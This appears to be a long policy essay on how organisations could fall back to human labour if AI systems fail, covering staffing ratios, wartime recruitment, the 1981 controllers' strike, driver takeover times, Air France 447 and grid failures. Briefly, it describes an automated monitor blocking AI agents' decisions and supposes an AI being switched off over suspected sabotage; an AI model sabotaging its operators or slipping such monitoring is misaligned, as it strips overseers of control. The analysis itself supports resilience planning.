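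Counting by cost gives a different number. OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. If a researcher costs the company $1,200 a day, a figure assumed only for illustration, those amounts would pay for about half a person and nearly six people.

### What the agents add

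A better measure is how many people it would take to get the same results. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data and found the company developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR gave a wide range, from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, and thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

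Suppose Anthropic had 2,000 researchers (again an invented figure) and had to keep up its doubled pace without agents. If the pace of research rises in proportion to the number of people, it would need 2,000 more. If the pace rises only with the square root, because people get in each other's way and chase the same ideas, it would need four times the staff, or 6,000 more. It would need 126,000 more only if the pace rose with the sixth root, so that 64 times the staff worked just twice as fast. That could be true of a project limited by computing power, but anyone who assumes it would need to justify it.

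So much machine labour can produce so little extra speed because some steps do not get faster. If agents make a fraction f of a project s times faster, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

With f at 60% and s at 10, the project goes about 2.2 times as fast. Even infinitely fast agents would raise that only to 2.5. The Decoder reports that people reviewing code have become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. OpenAI similarly expects its overall pace of research to lag behind its own figures. Before June, its agents' total running time was below its human researchers' total working time. By mid-August it was more than three times the researchers' total, but OpenAI does not claim that its research sped up to match.

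### Work that nobody would take back

Some of the work agents do would stop if it were handed back to people. In April 2026 an engineer at Anthropic set Claude to work on a persistent class of errors, and it made more than 800 fixes, which cut the error rate by a factor of a thousand. The engineer thought a person would have needed four years, according to The State of AI. A manager probably wouldn't give somebody four years to do it. Without Claude, the company would probably have fixed the worst few errors and tolerated the rest, so replacing the agent on that job may take close to zero people.

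OpenAI describes the same effect to customers as good for business. As agents improve, "more work becomes worth doing", and a company can fix a process that used to take too much of a specialist's time. This makes counting harder because, as a reader commented on a Redwood Research blog post, measures of AI's share of the work ignore how having AI changes what work a company does. Some of the new work may not be worth much. Another Redwood Research post guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of a company's code, its engineers would become less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to write a lot of code of very low value.

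A company that loses the use of a model may move the work to other models, as happened at OpenAI in August. After OpenAI restricted work on Astra, computing power for training experiments with models of that class fell by a further 59.2% in a week. Researchers moved about 85% of the lost computing to other models, and the total barely changed. This computing was for experiments, not the labour of agents, but nobody seems to have proposed doing the experiments some other way.

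A company can still lose people it would want back. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours where researchers brought broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions so its members could do other things. If the agents failed, researchers would again need people to help with broken experiments, and somebody would have to restart the sessions with whoever still knew how the systems worked. This troubleshooting existed before the agents did, so it belongs in the staffing ratio, unlike the 800 fixes.

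Monitoring agents is harder to classify. Anthropic's automated monitor examined more than a billion agent decisions during August, usually within seconds and before the agent could act, and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people saw about 50 of them. If the first monitor failed, Anthropic would need about 19,000 people to review the decisions at ten seconds each, but it would need none if it also stopped the agents.

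The staffing formula therefore works best where the number of cases does not depend on whether a machine handles them. Patients would still see doctors if no AI handled their claims, so the claims agency can expect about a million claims a day. The number of telephone calls depends partly on the machine, since people would make fewer if each one meant waiting for an operator and paying her wages. A research company sets most of its own workload and can reduce it on the day the agents stop.

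The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a future, sketched by Anthropic, in which a company of 100 people does the work of 100,000. If that company designed video games and lost its AI, it would make fewer games and wouldn't need to hire the other 99,900 people. If it instead had the contract to decide the country's benefit claims, a million claims would still arrive the next morning. At 15 minutes each, its 100 employees could decide about 1,900 of them.

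## Whether enough people could be recruited and trained

Between 1940 and 1944 the United States put 17 million more people to work. Its government was mobilizing for a world war and could draft men, ration materials and spend almost without limit. Few governments would try as hard after an AI failed, so the wartime record is a rough upper limit on what recruitment could achieve.

### The whole workforce and one industry

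The table uses annual averages from the *Midyear Economic Report of the President* (1947), except for the figures on women, which come from Long's *The Labor Force Under Changing Income and Employment* (1958).

| Millions of people | 1940 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians in work | 47.5 | 54.0 |
| Armed forces | 0.4 | 11.3 |
| Everyone at work, including the armed forces | 47.9 | 65.2 |
| Unemployed | 8.1 | 0.7 |
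| Women in the labour force | 14.1 | 19.5 |

The number of people at work rose by 36%, but most of the extra people went into the armed forces. Civilian employment grew by only 14%.

About 7.5 million of the 17.3 million extra workers came out of unemployment. The other 9.9 million came from growth in the labour force. By Long's figures, 3.8 million of these were under 25, 3.4 million were women aged 25 to 64, and 0.7 million were 65 or older. Men aged 25 to 64 added only 2 million, because 94% of them were already in the labour force in 1940. EBSCO's *6.6 Million Women Enter the U.S. Labor Force*, which counts only women with jobs, reports a rise from 12 million in 1940 to 18.6 million in 1945.

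The aircraft industry grew far faster, from fewer than 100,000 workers in January 1940 to about 2.1 million in November 1943, according to *Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry* (Levenson 1944), a study for the Bureau of Labor Statistics. This increase of at least 21-fold overstates recruitment because Levenson counted people at car factories and other plants that took on aircraft work, many of whom had only changed what they made. Employment at the plants that assembled airframes is a better measure.

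| | Workers in airframe plants | Multiple of January 1940 | Everyone at work in the US (yearly average) | Multiple of 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1940 | 134,000 | 2.3 | 47.9 million | 1 |
| End of 1941 | 313,000 | 5.3 | 51.8 million | 1.08 |
| End of 1942 | 730,000 | 12.4 | 57.6 million | 1.20 |
| November 1943 | 936,000 | 15.9 | 63.3 million | 1.32 |
| August 1944 | 769,000 | 13.0 | 65.2 million | 1.36 |

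At this pace, a single function could close a staffing ratio of about 2 in one year, 5 in two years, 12 in three and 16 in just under four. The whole economy closed a ratio of only 1.36 in four years.

The two limits differ so much because an aircraft plant could hire waitresses, farmhands and shop assistants, and the rest of the country could spare them. Even at its peak, the aircraft industry employed only about one in thirty workers. If all industries had tried to grow sixteenfold at once, they would have had to take workers from each other.

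Suppose AI does a share a of all the work in an economy, and people, all of them busy, do the rest. If the AI stops, the staffing ratio for the whole economy is

1 / (1 − a)

This reaches 1.36 when a is about 26%. If AI did much more than a quarter of the work, a recruitment drive as large as the wartime one could not replace it, even after four years. (If the AI had put people out of work, there would be more of them to recruit.)

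The claims agency's prospects look better because it has only one function. With 5,000 trained staff and 15 minutes a claim, it has a staffing ratio of 10.5 and needs 47,600 more people. The airframe plants added slightly more than that, 49,500 workers, in December 1942 alone.

But about 680,000 people already worked in those plants and could train the newcomers, while the agency would have 5,000 people to do this. From January 1940 to the end of 1942, airframe employment grew by about 7.4% a month. At that rate the agency would need two years and nine months to reach full strength, and by then more than 600 million claims would be waiting.

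A return to manual telephone switching would be even harder. It would take two or three million operators, which is not many more people than made aircraft in 1943. But fewer than 1,500 people would be available to train them.

### What made the surge possible

The first condition was idle labour. Unemployment averaged 14.6% in 1940, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1940 to date*, and the annual average never exceeded 9.7% from 1942 to 2003. Many of the women who went to work during the war had not been looking for jobs, but more than half of American women are already in the labour force now. If unemployment fell from 5% to its wartime low of 1.2%, the number of people in work would rise by only about 4%. An economy that lost its AI while most people had jobs would therefore have far fewer spare workers than the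 United States had in 1940.

Employers also split skilled jobs into simple steps. Levenson explains that airframe plants could break down many jobs so that inexperienced women could do them after "only nominal training". Managers were reluctant to hire women at first, but the number of women in these plants rose from 18,700 in January 1942 to 370,300 by November 1943, when they made up about two-fifths of the workforce. Engine and propeller plants needed a higher proportion of skilled workers and hired fewer women.

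A claims agency could split up some of its work too. One clerk could check identities, another could look for duplicate bills, and a third could compare the item with a list of what the scheme covers. A new clerk might learn any of these jobs in a few days. But somebody must still decide whether an unusual treatment was justified, and splitting the work does not make that easier. Knowing where to split a job also takes experience, so an agency should decide how to divide the work before its last experienced clerks leave.

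Training was the third condition. In August 1940 the government set up Training Within Industry, a programme staffed by training and personnel experts borrowed from industry, as the War Production Board explained in *More Production Through Training*. One of its first problems was a shortage of 350 lens grinders. The programme cut their training from sixty months to less than four, according to a summary of its final report on the website AllAboutLean. The new workers presumably learned a narrower job, since four months is too short to learn a craft that had taken five years.

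Teachers in the Training Within Industry programme mostly trained supervisors, who then trained workers. The War Manpower Commission's *Training Within Industry Program* describes its subject as what management can do to train supervisors. A standard course had five two-hour sessions for a group of ten. In the course on giving instruction, supervisors learned to prepare the worker, demonstrate the job, have the worker try it, and check back later. If 50 teachers each took two groups a week, they could train 1,000 supervisors a week. If each of those supervisors then trained ten people, the programme would reach 10,000 workers.

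An agency could copy the method quickly, because the course is short and needs little equipment. Supervisors who know the work would be harder to find. A wartime foreman might never have trained anyone, but he knew how to run the lathe. If an AI has decided claims for ten years, the supervisors may know only how to supervise the AI. Another AI could perhaps teach the new clerks, provided the agency still trusted it and it had not failed for the same reason as the first.

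The aircraft industry could also borrow tools and managers from car companies, which already knew how to make complicated machines in large numbers. Ford, Buick, Chevrolet and Packard made aircraft engines, and when employment in engine plants peaked, half the workers there were under car-industry management. *The Production Record*, a chapter of an official air force history, describes aircraft-making as changing in four years from "a handwork to a mass production industry".

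This change raised output as much as recruitment did. Airframe plants delivered 21 pounds of aircraft per employee in January 1941 and 96 pounds in May 1944, so output could keep rising in 1944 while the number of workers fell. A manual claims office might also become faster with practice, but it would be moving away from mass production and would have to find computers, forms and office space for people who did not work there a month earlier. It could borrow experienced managers only if other agencies still processed anything by hand.

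The aircraft industry also had time to expand, whereas an agency might get no warning of an AI failure. The industry started expanding in 1940, and by the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 its airframe plants employed over five times as many people as when the expansion began.

### Replacing 11,400 air traffic controllers

On 3 August 1981, members of the US air traffic controllers' union went on strike. President Reagan gave them 48 hours to return, then fired those who did not. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, examined the results that August and September. Its *Air Traffic Control System* reports that about 11,400 of the 17,272 controllers walked out, and that the system could still handle 75 to 83% of the airline flights scheduled before the strike.

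About 3,000 supervisors and 2,000 controllers who had stayed at work kept the system going, with some 900 military controllers. That was well under half the usual number of people. They managed because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control, had a contingency plan. It limited how many aircraft could enter the system and spread them out, so that fewer people could cope with the busy hours. The FAA also thought it had employed more controllers than it needed. (The 75 to 83% covers only scheduled airline flights, and restrictions on private flying also reduced the work.)

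The first weeks of the strike are strong evidence that a skilled operation can survive a sudden loss of staff if it has a plan and can ration its service. But everyone who stepped in already knew the work. The supervisors had been controllers, and the military had trained its controllers to handle military flights. An organisation whose supervisors have never done the job could not do the same.

Replacing the lost skill took much longer. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programmes for Congress, counted the controllers qualified to work every position in their area. There were 13,200 before the strike and about 3,400 after it. Four years later, in September 1985, there were still only about 9,300, according to GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1986). Their number had grown 2.7-fold, while airframe plants had grown almost sixteenfold in slightly less time.

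The FAA tried to train people faster. Before the strike, a new controller took four to five years to qualify fully. Afterwards, the government waived the rules on how long people had to spend in each grade, which cut that time by about half. But the FAA lost about half of its recruits in training, when it had expected to lose 35%. It blamed this mainly on applicants having less experience of aviation and on problems with its entrance tests.

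The losses were worst at the centres that control aircraft between airports. About 42% of recruits dropped out or failed at the FAA's academy, as did 35% of those who went on to train at a centre. About 38% of recruits (0.58 × 0.65) would therefore complete this route, so the FAA would have to recruit roughly 2,650 people to get 1,000 qualified controllers. An agency that uses the staffing formula to plan its hiring also needs to divide the result by its pass rate.

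Official totals made the recovery look faster than it was. In April 1985 the FAA told Congress that its centres had 82% of the "operational controllers" they needed, a category that included trainees certified on at least two positions. Five months later, only 53% of the controllers at those centres were fully qualified. By then the FAA had met its overall target of about 12,500 controllers, several thousand fewer than it had employed before the strike.

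The shortage affected safety as well as capacity. The Flight Safety Foundation, an independent group that GAO consulted, concluded that the system was less safe than before the strike. Most of the controllers, supervisors and managers whom GAO surveyed still rated its overall safety adequate or better, but GAO recommended that the FAA restrict air traffic until it had enough qualified people. When GAO made this recommendation, nearly five years after the strike, traffic had reached record levels.

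In GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1989), controllers were still reporting shortages, heavy workloads and too much overtime. In October 1991 the FAA was still about 700 controllers, or 4%, short of its goal of 18,300, according to GAO's *FAA Staffing* (1991). The goal had risen partly because traffic had grown, so the 1981 strike did not cause the whole shortfall.

If the claims agency could add qualified people only as fast as the FAA did, it would take nearly ten years to reach the staff it needs, which is 10.5 times what it has. The comparison is pessimistic, because a mistake about a doctor's bill is less dangerous than one in air traffic control, and the FAA was not trying to grow tenfold. Still, the time needed to train people for work that requires individual judgement is probably closer to that for air traffic control than for riveting.

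### Calling back the retired

Organisations can avoid much of this training by recalling people who used to do the work. In March 2020, as covid patients filled hospitals, New York State appealed for retired doctors and nurses, and tens of thousands of health workers volunteered. Britain made a similar appeal, but in both places hospitals used far fewer people than had volunteered.

Managers had to check each volunteer's licence, find a hospital that needed their skills and arrange some retraining. Many were also old enough for the virus to be a serious danger to them, a problem that retired claims clerks would not have. A list of volunteers is therefore a poor estimate of how many people would be at their desks a week later. The agency would get a better estimate by calling some of them in for a day and counting who arrives.

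How long people had been away also mattered. Although it badly needed doctors, Britain's General Medical Council at first gave temporary registration only to those who had left within the previous three years, then extended this to six.

### Whether displaced workers would form a reserve

Some people would answer that AI creates its own reserve of trained workers. If it puts a million clerks out of work, a million people who know the job are available when it fails. They would be better prepared than the unemployed of 1940, most of whom had never built an aircraft.

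Workers displaced by AI could considerably raise the limit on how many people the whole economy could recruit. If AI replaced 30% of workers and did exactly the work they used to do, those workers would in principle be just enough to take it back. But organisations often use cheap automation to do more work than people did before. If the AI handled five times the old volume, the same people could take back only a fifth of it, so they would be enough only if the extra work could stop.

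The dismissed controllers show what can happen to such a reserve. Five years after the strike, GAO's *FAA Staffing* (1986) found that 94% of them were interested in returning. Many expected to retrain and requalify easily, although GAO did not know how long this would take. About 97% had jobs, mostly at lower pay than at the FAA, and 23% had moved to find work.

The reserve of former staff was larger and more willing to return than one might expect, but hardly any of them were out of work. Hiring them back would have meant taking them from other employers. One agency could do that easily enough, but it would become a problem if every agency tried at once.

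The government also mostly kept the dismissed controllers out until 1993, and GAO found that over 60% of the existing workforce, and 85% of managers at the largest facilities, opposed rehiring them. Most of that opposition came from the strike, and people who lost their jobs to a machine would probably face less of it. But they might refuse to return, particularly if the agency planned to dismiss them again as soon as the AI was working.

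A reserve also shrinks and loses skill. Suppose the claims agency once had 50,000 clerks and let 45,000 go. Each year, 5% of those former clerks die, retire for good or become impossible to trace. Half of the rest would come back if asked. Suppose too that each year away costs them 10% of their working speed, the same rate of loss that Gan and Gan assumed for human checkers. Added to the 5,000 who stayed, they would do the work of this many fully trained people:

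| Years since the layoffs | Equivalent trained staff | Staffing ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24,200 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 15,300 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 9,700 | 5.4 |

Even after ten years, the former clerks would halve the original ratio of 10.5. Skill is the least certain part of the calculation. People usually relearn a job faster than they learned it, so a few weeks of practice might restore much of the lost speed. But the rules may have changed while they were away, and a clerk who confidently applies the old ones could be worse than a beginner.

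The agency could prevent some of this decay by paying former clerks to return for ten working days a year, as armies do with reservists. At A$100,000 for a year of about 217 working days, 20,000 reservists would cost about A$92 million a year in wages, compared with A$2 billion to employ them full time. If they all came back at full speed, the agency would have 25,000 people and could decide nearly half its claims by hand.

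Ten days may be too few, and other employers would have to let the reservists go for months if the AI failed. The agency could learn a good deal about whether ten days is enough by timing the reservists as they decide real claims without the AI during those days.

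## Whether people can take over in time

Even trained people need time to take over, and how much time they have depends on the work. If the claims agency had all the clerks it needed, it could wait an hour for them to start after the AI failed, but a driver whose car hands back control on a motorway may have seven seconds.

Takeover latency consists of three delays: the time a person needs to notice the call to take over and reach the controls, to rebuild situation awareness, and to start performing well enough to prevent harm. These delays overlap because people often act before they understand what is going on. Researchers have measured reactions far more often than understanding, perhaps because a simulator can record when a driver touches the brake but not when the driver understands why braking is needed.

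### How fast drivers react

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. In nearly all of them, a simulated car drove itself until an alarm sounded or a danger appeared, and the researchers timed how long the driver took to brake, steer or press a button. The studies' 520 average times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds.

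The longest of these takeover times came from a test that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. People with more time tend to use more of it, for example to check their mirrors or adjust their seat, so a long takeover time does not prove that they could not take over faster. The average was 2.25 seconds in the most urgent situations and 3.95 in the least urgent. Holding a phone or tablet added about 1.3 seconds. Drivers were about a second faster the second time they took over. Most of the studies tested the same people repeatedly, so their results make drivers look faster than they would be on the road, where they might go years between takeovers.

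Averages also don't show how long the slowest drivers take, and the averages in these studies left out people who never reacted. Suppose takeover times follow a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses, with a median of 2.5 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. The average is then 2.8 seconds, close to the one Zhang and colleagues found, but 2% of drivers take longer than 7 seconds. At 10,000 takeovers a day, 200 would be that slow. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which non-urgent takeovers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds.

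Drivers can also react quickly but badly. In several of the experiments, drivers with little time braked or steered violently. Zhang and colleagues caution that their results cannot show how much warning is safe. They report that Radlmayr and Bengler considered less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, while Walch and colleagues thought 10 seconds seemed adequate.

### How long drivers need to understand the road

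The most widely used account of situation awareness, by the engineer Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. A person can take hold of a steering wheel without having reached any of these levels.

In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (2017), Lu, Coster and de Winter showed 34 young drivers animated clips of a three-lane motorway, seen from the driver's seat. The clips lasted between 1 and 20 seconds and showed four or six other cars. After each clip, the drivers placed the cars on a plan of the road and marked each one as faster than their own car, slower, or the same speed.

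The drivers got better at judging how many cars there were as the clips lengthened to about 7 seconds, and at placing them up to about 12 seconds. Their estimates of relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds, in which time their own car, travelling at 28 metres a second, would have gone 560 metres. The task was also easier than a real takeover, because the drivers were already watching the screen and did not have to steer. Lu and colleagues cite simulator research suggesting that drivers may need 20 or 40 seconds to control the car steadily again.

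On average, drivers who felt they had too little time performed no worse than the others. An operator's feeling of being ready is therefore weak evidence that a handover has worked.

People's awareness also starts to fade before any alarm sounds. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995), people did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's judgement, which then failed. Those with poorer situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. People who had kept more control beforehand did much better, and Endsley and Kiris thought this was most likely because the others had stopped working the problem out and started passively watching.

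Leaving people part of the work might help them take over in time, but *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* notes that few studies had systematically tested different degrees of automation, and that their results were "somewhat mixed".

### Air France 447

On the evening of 31 May 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. A few hours later, over the Atlantic, the captain went to rest and left two co-pilots in charge. About eight minutes later, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected because it no longer had reliable readings.

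The co-pilot who was flying announced almost immediately that he had the controls. By the measure used in the driving experiments, this was an excellent takeover. He then pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to nearly 38,000 while losing speed. The flight computers had switched to alternate law, a mode that lacks the usual protection against stalling. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and a pilot recovers by lowering the nose. About 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound continuously, but the co-pilot kept the nose up for most of the remaining flight.

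The captain returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection. By then the probes were working again, but the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. The stall warning had also become misleading. It stopped when the measured speed was very low, and started again when the co-pilot briefly lowered the nose and the reading rose, so the right action set off the alarm. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

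The BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, concluded in 2012 that the crew of Air France Flight 447 never understood that they were stalling. Neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand or handling unreliable airspeed at high altitude. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar aircraft and landed safely, so it was possible to handle the failure. The BEA also criticised the cockpit's displays and warnings, and we cannot tell from one accident how much lost skill contributed. But this crew had four minutes, far longer than drivers had in any of the driving experiments, and never regained situation awareness.

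### Which skills pilots keep

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a similar position, using a simulator in which every airspeed display was wrong in the same way. Fifteen followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. Fourteen then lowered the nose, but only five added thrust, and half of the pilots set off the warning at least four times. The test was harsher than a real flight in one respect, because the assistant in the other seat obeyed instructions but gave no advice.

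The pilots could still mostly hold a course, height and speed by hand, though only two of them ever practised with all the automation off. They had more trouble with the thinking that a computer usually does for them. When they had to navigate with older radio beacons, which none of them still practised, only one finished the exercise without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum height, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing.

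Pilots whose thoughts strayed from the flight more often during the session also set off more stall warnings (a correlation of 0.76). Passive watching may have harmed their performance, but some people may also simply be less attentive. Pilots who had practised with puzzling instrument readings in training handled the faults no better than the others. Casner and colleagues did not test a comparison group of pilots who fly without automation, so the experiment cannot show how much skill the 16 pilots had lost.

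The results are more worrying for offices than for cockpits, because a claims clerk's skill is almost entirely mental. Medicine provides some evidence that mental skills can fade in ordinary work. Gan and Gan cite a study of bowel examinations (colonoscopies) at hospitals that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths. In examinations done without the AI, the share in which doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% before the AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in the patients could explain some of the drop.

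### The hardest moments and the least practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this keeps happening. Designers automate a job because people make mistakes, but they leave the operator the parts they don't know how to automate. The operator also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails, without the everyday work that would have kept her in practice.

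If the machine has failed, something is probably wrong with the plant too, so the operator who takes over needs more skill than on an ordinary day. She also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge observed that operators who ran industrial processes by hand might arrive a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator called in by an alarm doesn't have that time to prepare.

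Bainbridge noticed that the first automated plants relied on people who had learned the work by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have that experience. She also thought that the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would hardly ever take over. Her argument is about people's ability to take over, not about overall safety. Flying became far safer as cockpits became more automated, but a system that fails less often can still leave people less able to cope when it does fail.

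The mathematician Norbert Wiener had made a different argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). It applies even to operators who are fully practiced. Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand any machine they built. But a machine could finish its task long before they understood it, so their criticism would come too late to matter and they would have control only in theory. He compared this to a driver who sees a wall but hits it before he can react.

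Practice and better design help with Bainbridge's problem, but no amount of practice helps with Wiener's once the machine is fast enough. He therefore advised being very sure of the machine's purpose before starting it.

### The time needed and the time available

Of the operations in the table below, only the electricity grid needs a calculation. When a large power station suddenly cuts out, the other generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls. Without any automatic response, it falls at

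f × P / (2 × E) hertz per second

Here f is the normal frequency, P is the power lost, and E is the energy stored in the spinning generators. If a 50-hertz grid with 200 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy loses 2 gigawatts, its frequency falls by 0.25 hertz a second. At that rate, it would take about five seconds to reach 48.8 hertz, the level at which Britain's grid automatically cuts off some customers.

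| Operation and failure | Time before serious harm | Time people need |
|---|---|---|
| Driving at 28 metres a second, obstacle 200 metres ahead | 7 seconds | 2 to 3 seconds to react, 7 to 20 or more to understand the traffic |
| Flying, loss of airspeed readings (Air France 447) | 46 seconds to the continuous stall warning, 4 minutes 23 seconds to impact | A second or two to react; the crew never understood |
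| Grid balancing, loss of 2 gigawatts | 5 seconds | Several minutes to bring in other power stations |
| Trading, runaway orders (Knight Capital) | About 1 second to pass the firm's $2 million limit | 45 minutes to stop the software |
| Claims processing, AI switched off | 30 days to the first late payment | A day for practised clerks, weeks for new ones |

(The times people need for the grid and for claims are rough estimates.)

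Of the five operations, only claims processing gives people time to spare. A driver can brake in time for an obstacle but probably can't also work out whether the next lane is free. In grid balancing, trading and automated ship defence, the systems act faster than people can.

An operation may run too fast for people in some parts but not in others. On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a British power line, and a gas power station and a wind farm lost output within seconds. Batteries and other power stations responded automatically. That was not enough, and 76 seconds after the strike, automatic switches cut off about a million customers. Control room staff then arranged enough extra power to return the frequency to normal within five minutes of the strike. People could not run the whole grid by hand, but they can handle the work that takes minutes if machines handle whatever must happen within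 seconds.

### Code that nobody has read

Wiener's worry about understanding a machine too late applies to whole organisations when AI writes their software. When AI agents change a system faster than people can read the changes, what programmers call "comprehension debt" builds up, until no engineer understands the whole system well enough to diagnose a new kind of failure.

Hindustan Times reports that the phrase came up after a Microsoft outage in November 2026 that disrupted email, Teams and other services worldwide. Healthy servers had started failing automated health checks, so their work moved to other servers, which became overloaded and failed in turn. Early on, Microsoft wrongly announced that it had fully fixed the problem. It took the company fourteen hours to report signs of improvement.

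The Microsoft outage is poor evidence about AI. Microsoft has not blamed AI-written code for it, although the company's chief executive said in April 2025 that AI was writing as much as 30% of its code. Most of the people who raised concerns about comprehension debt were executives at other technology companies. AT&T's network failed in a similar cascade in 1990, when people wrote all the code, and recovery took nine hours.

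Suppose agents have written 2 million lines of code for the claims agency, which has 20 programmers who can each read 200 lines an hour for six hours a day. Together they can read 24,000 lines a day, so reading everything would take 83 working days. If error messages narrow the fault to 2% of the code, the programmers could read that part in less than two days, but the service can be down for only an hour.

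Adding programmers would help less than adding clerks. Two hundred programmers could read all the code in just over eight days, but each would have read only 10,000 lines, and somebody would still have to work out how the pieces fit together. If the agents also change 30,000 lines a day, the original 20 programmers would fall 6,000 lines further behind each day.

Compilers are only a partial precedent for relying on code that nobody has read. Hardly any programmer checks the machine code that a compiler produces from a written program, but the compiler applies fixed rules that thousands of people have tested, and the programmer can still read the original. A stronger reason to think people could take over in time is that another AI can read the code and explain it to them. That could shorten 83 days to an afternoon, provided the agency has a model that it still trusts and that still works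 during the outage. If the agency turned its AI off because it suspected sabotage, an explanation from a similar model wouldn't be worth much.

Shailesh Dhuri, who runs the research firm Decimal Point Analytics, recommends making a named person accountable for each change, recording design decisions, and reviewing changes more closely where they could do more damage. Good records would save time during a failure, but accountability alone would not, because someone who signs off 300 changes a day cannot have understood them.

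Gan and Gan distinguish three kinds of reviewer who may miss an error: an expert who hasn't followed the current situation, someone who defers to the machine, and someone whose skill has faded. Each needs a different remedy. A good briefing would help the expert but do little for someone who no longer knows what a fault looks like.

Reviewers whose skills have faded can quickly catch more errors by being more suspicious. In Gan and Gan's illustration, reviewers catch only 21.5% of errors when the automated checker first fails, while wrongly flagging 5% of sound work. If they accept a false-alarm rate of 20%, they catch 50.6% of errors without becoming any more skilled. For an agency that reviews 1,000 changes a day, nearly all of them sound, this means about 200 needless investigations a day instead of 50. That could be reasonable for a few days, but every investigation takes up somebody's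 time during an emergency.

Gan and Gan think that in the longer term people may not have to keep doing all the old work, because simulations and exercises in independent diagnosis might preserve enough skill. Tests would have to confirm this, and regulators have not always made such checks. In 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, but in 2016 government inspectors found that it could not easily tell how often they did.

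### Building in more time

When people can't respond fast enough, engineers can sometimes slow the emergency to give them more time. In several countries, nuclear designers must assume that operators do nothing useful for the first 30 minutes of an accident, so automatic systems have to keep the reactor safe for that long. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 reactor to stay cool for 72 hours without operator action or outside power.

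The delay comes from simple physics. A reactor's fuel goes on producing heat after shutdown, and water can absorb that heat by boiling. It takes about 2.26 million joules to boil away a kilogram of water that is already at boiling point, so M kilograms of water can absorb Q watts for roughly

2,260,000 × M / Q seconds

A tank of 2,000 tonnes would absorb an average of 18 megawatts for about 70 hours. In that time, operators can read the instruments, argue about what they mean and call in somebody who knows more.

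This is a strong reply to the view that human slowness alone rules out taking over in time. Designers can do the same elsewhere, for instance by giving a car longer-range sensors, as Zhang and colleagues recommend. But to give drivers 20 seconds at 28 metres a second, the sensors would have to detect an obstacle 560 metres away, perhaps around a bend.

The approach works only if something can absorb the delay, as water does in a reactor and a queue does at the claims agency. A trading firm has nothing similar, because an order that waits ten minutes may no longer be worth placing. Software has a partial equivalent, because engineers can return to an earlier version. Govind Rammurthy, head of the security company eScan, told Hindustan Times that no configuration change should go live unless engineers can fully reverse it within minutes. His rule would give people time to deal with a faulty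 update, but it would not help with a fault that has been in the code for a year or with payments that have already gone out.

People must also be able to do the work when the time runs out. After 72 hours, a small crew with pumps has to refill the AP1000's tank. The claims agency's 30 days are enough for practised clerks to start work, but hiring the rest would take years.

People can even waste the extra time meant to help them. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, emergency cooling pumps started automatically about two minutes into the accident. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and soon cut back the flow. They took more than two hours to realise that a valve had stuck open and was letting the water out, and by then the core had begun to melt.

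## What happened when automated operations fell back to people

Planners can estimate staffing, training and takeover time separately, but in a real failure all three matter at once. In the seven incidents below, from 1968 to 2026, people had to do work that computers normally did, or had more work than they could keep up with. The useful facts about each incident are how much work the operation normally did, how much people managed by hand, what the organisation dropped, how long the disruption lasted, and what ended it.

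### Crews who could still work the equipment

On 23 December 2015, hackers took over control-room computers at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations. About 225,000 customers lost power. The hackers also damaged the devices that carried commands to the substations, so operators could not simply close the breakers again from the control room.

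Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. Everyone had power again within about six hours. The companies still did not have full remote control two months later, and crews kept switching some substations by hand.

This was the most complete return to manual work in any of the seven incidents. It took few people because closing one breaker can reconnect thousands of homes, and the breaker then stays closed. The labour depends on the number of breakers, not on how much electricity flows through them. Benefit claims are different, because a clerk has to decide each one separately. The three companies also only distributed electricity, and the rest of the national grid kept its automatic controls, including those that have to act within seconds.

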